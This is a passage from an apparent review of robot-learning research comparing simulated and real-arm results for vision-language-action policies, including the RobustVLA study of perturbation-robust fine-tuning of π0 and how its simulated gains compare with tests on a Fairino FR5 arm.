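In both settings, the policies do well when the familiar movement is still correct and badly when the scene requires another one. The failures on the real robot are too frequent to be chance, since 3 successes in 40 trials gives a 95% interval of only 3% to 20% for the success rate. Chen and colleagues' policies trained on four layouts usually succeeded at the new positions, so the arm could reach them.

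This is good evidence that the weakness is not just a product of the simulator. It doesn't show that a LIBERO-PRO score predicts a real success rate, because the tasks, layouts and training data all differ. The one-layout policy also had unusually narrow training, which was necessary to test the effect of narrow demonstrations. A policy trained on more varied real data might do much better.

The three training methods also rank in the same order in simulation and on the arm. Varied layouts in pairs did best, followed by varied layouts without pairing, then the original kind of demonstrations. Varied layouts clearly help in both settings. The further benefit of pairing is less certain on the arm, where there were 35 successes in 40 attempts with pairing and 30 in 40 without. Equally good policies could easily differ by that much.

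In the real swapped-position test, the policy with varied layouts succeeded in 12 of 14 trials, and the version with pairing succeeded in all 20 of its trials. Neither of these companion policies had trained on the overlapping layout, so practice in that layout can't explain their success.

### When the ranking holds but the size of the gain doesn't

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested in *RobustVLA* whether training against disturbances helps both in simulation and on a real arm. Their conference paper, *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, appeared at ICLR in 2026. The method fine-tunes π0 to predict the demonstrated actions even when its images or instructions have changed, and concentrates on the disturbances that increase the training loss most. It also adds small errors to the demonstrated actions, chosen to maximize the loss, and trains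 on these altered actions.

Across 17 kinds of disturbance to simulated LIBERO tasks, average success was 62.6% for π0 and 76.6% for RobustVLA, a gain of 14.0 points. Without disturbances, π0 scored 96.0% and RobustVLA 95.5%. The gain was 27.4 points for disturbed camera images, 8.8 for errors in the arm's actions, 7.6 for altered instructions and 2.0 for changes to the environment. Disturbed images account for more than two thirds of the overall gain.

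The real-robot test used a Fairino FR5 arm and four tasks, such as placing bread on a plate, with 25 demonstrations per task. All the policies succeeded every time without disturbances. Each policy then ran ten trials per task under each of four kinds of disturbance, or 160 trials in total. RobustVLA's success rate was 65.6 points higher than π0's, or 105 more successes. π0 therefore succeeded in at most 34.4% of these trials, compared with 62.6% in simulation.

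Guo and colleagues attribute the larger gain to the small number of real demonstrations, which caused the ordinary policies to overfit. A further experiment on one task supports this explanation.

| Demonstrations | π0 (%) | RobustVLA (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 37.5 | 92.5 | 55.0 |
| 50 | 60.0 | 92.5 | 32.5 |
| 100 | 65.0 | 95.0 | 30.0 |

More demonstrations helped π0 and reduced the gap, but the gap at 100 was still twice the average gain in simulation.

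The choice of disturbances may explain some of the remaining difference, because only the camera image disturbances were the same in both settings. Simulated action errors included random noise and a constant offset, while on the real arm Guo and colleagues disturbed the motor calibration and the serial connection. Instead of rewording instructions in writing, they used a speech recogniser's transcripts of speech that included dialect, unusual word order and irrelevant remarks. They changed the environment with neon light and extra objects, but left out the simulated pushes because real ones could have damaged the robot. The real and simulated disturbances have no common scale, so some of the real ones may have been more severe.

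The failures reported on the real robot fit the disturbances. The ordinary policies missed the bowl or knocked it over when there were action errors, and sometimes put the cup beside the table instead of the plate when the instructions were garbled. But without counts of the same failures in simulation, a reader can't tell whether the policies failed in the same ways in both settings.

The FR5 results support the simulated finding that this training makes π0 more robust, but the simulation predicted the size of the improvement poorly. The FR5 results also don't show whether a simulated test of grounding carries over to hardware, because none of the four kinds of disturbance deliberately moved the target or changed the requested result.
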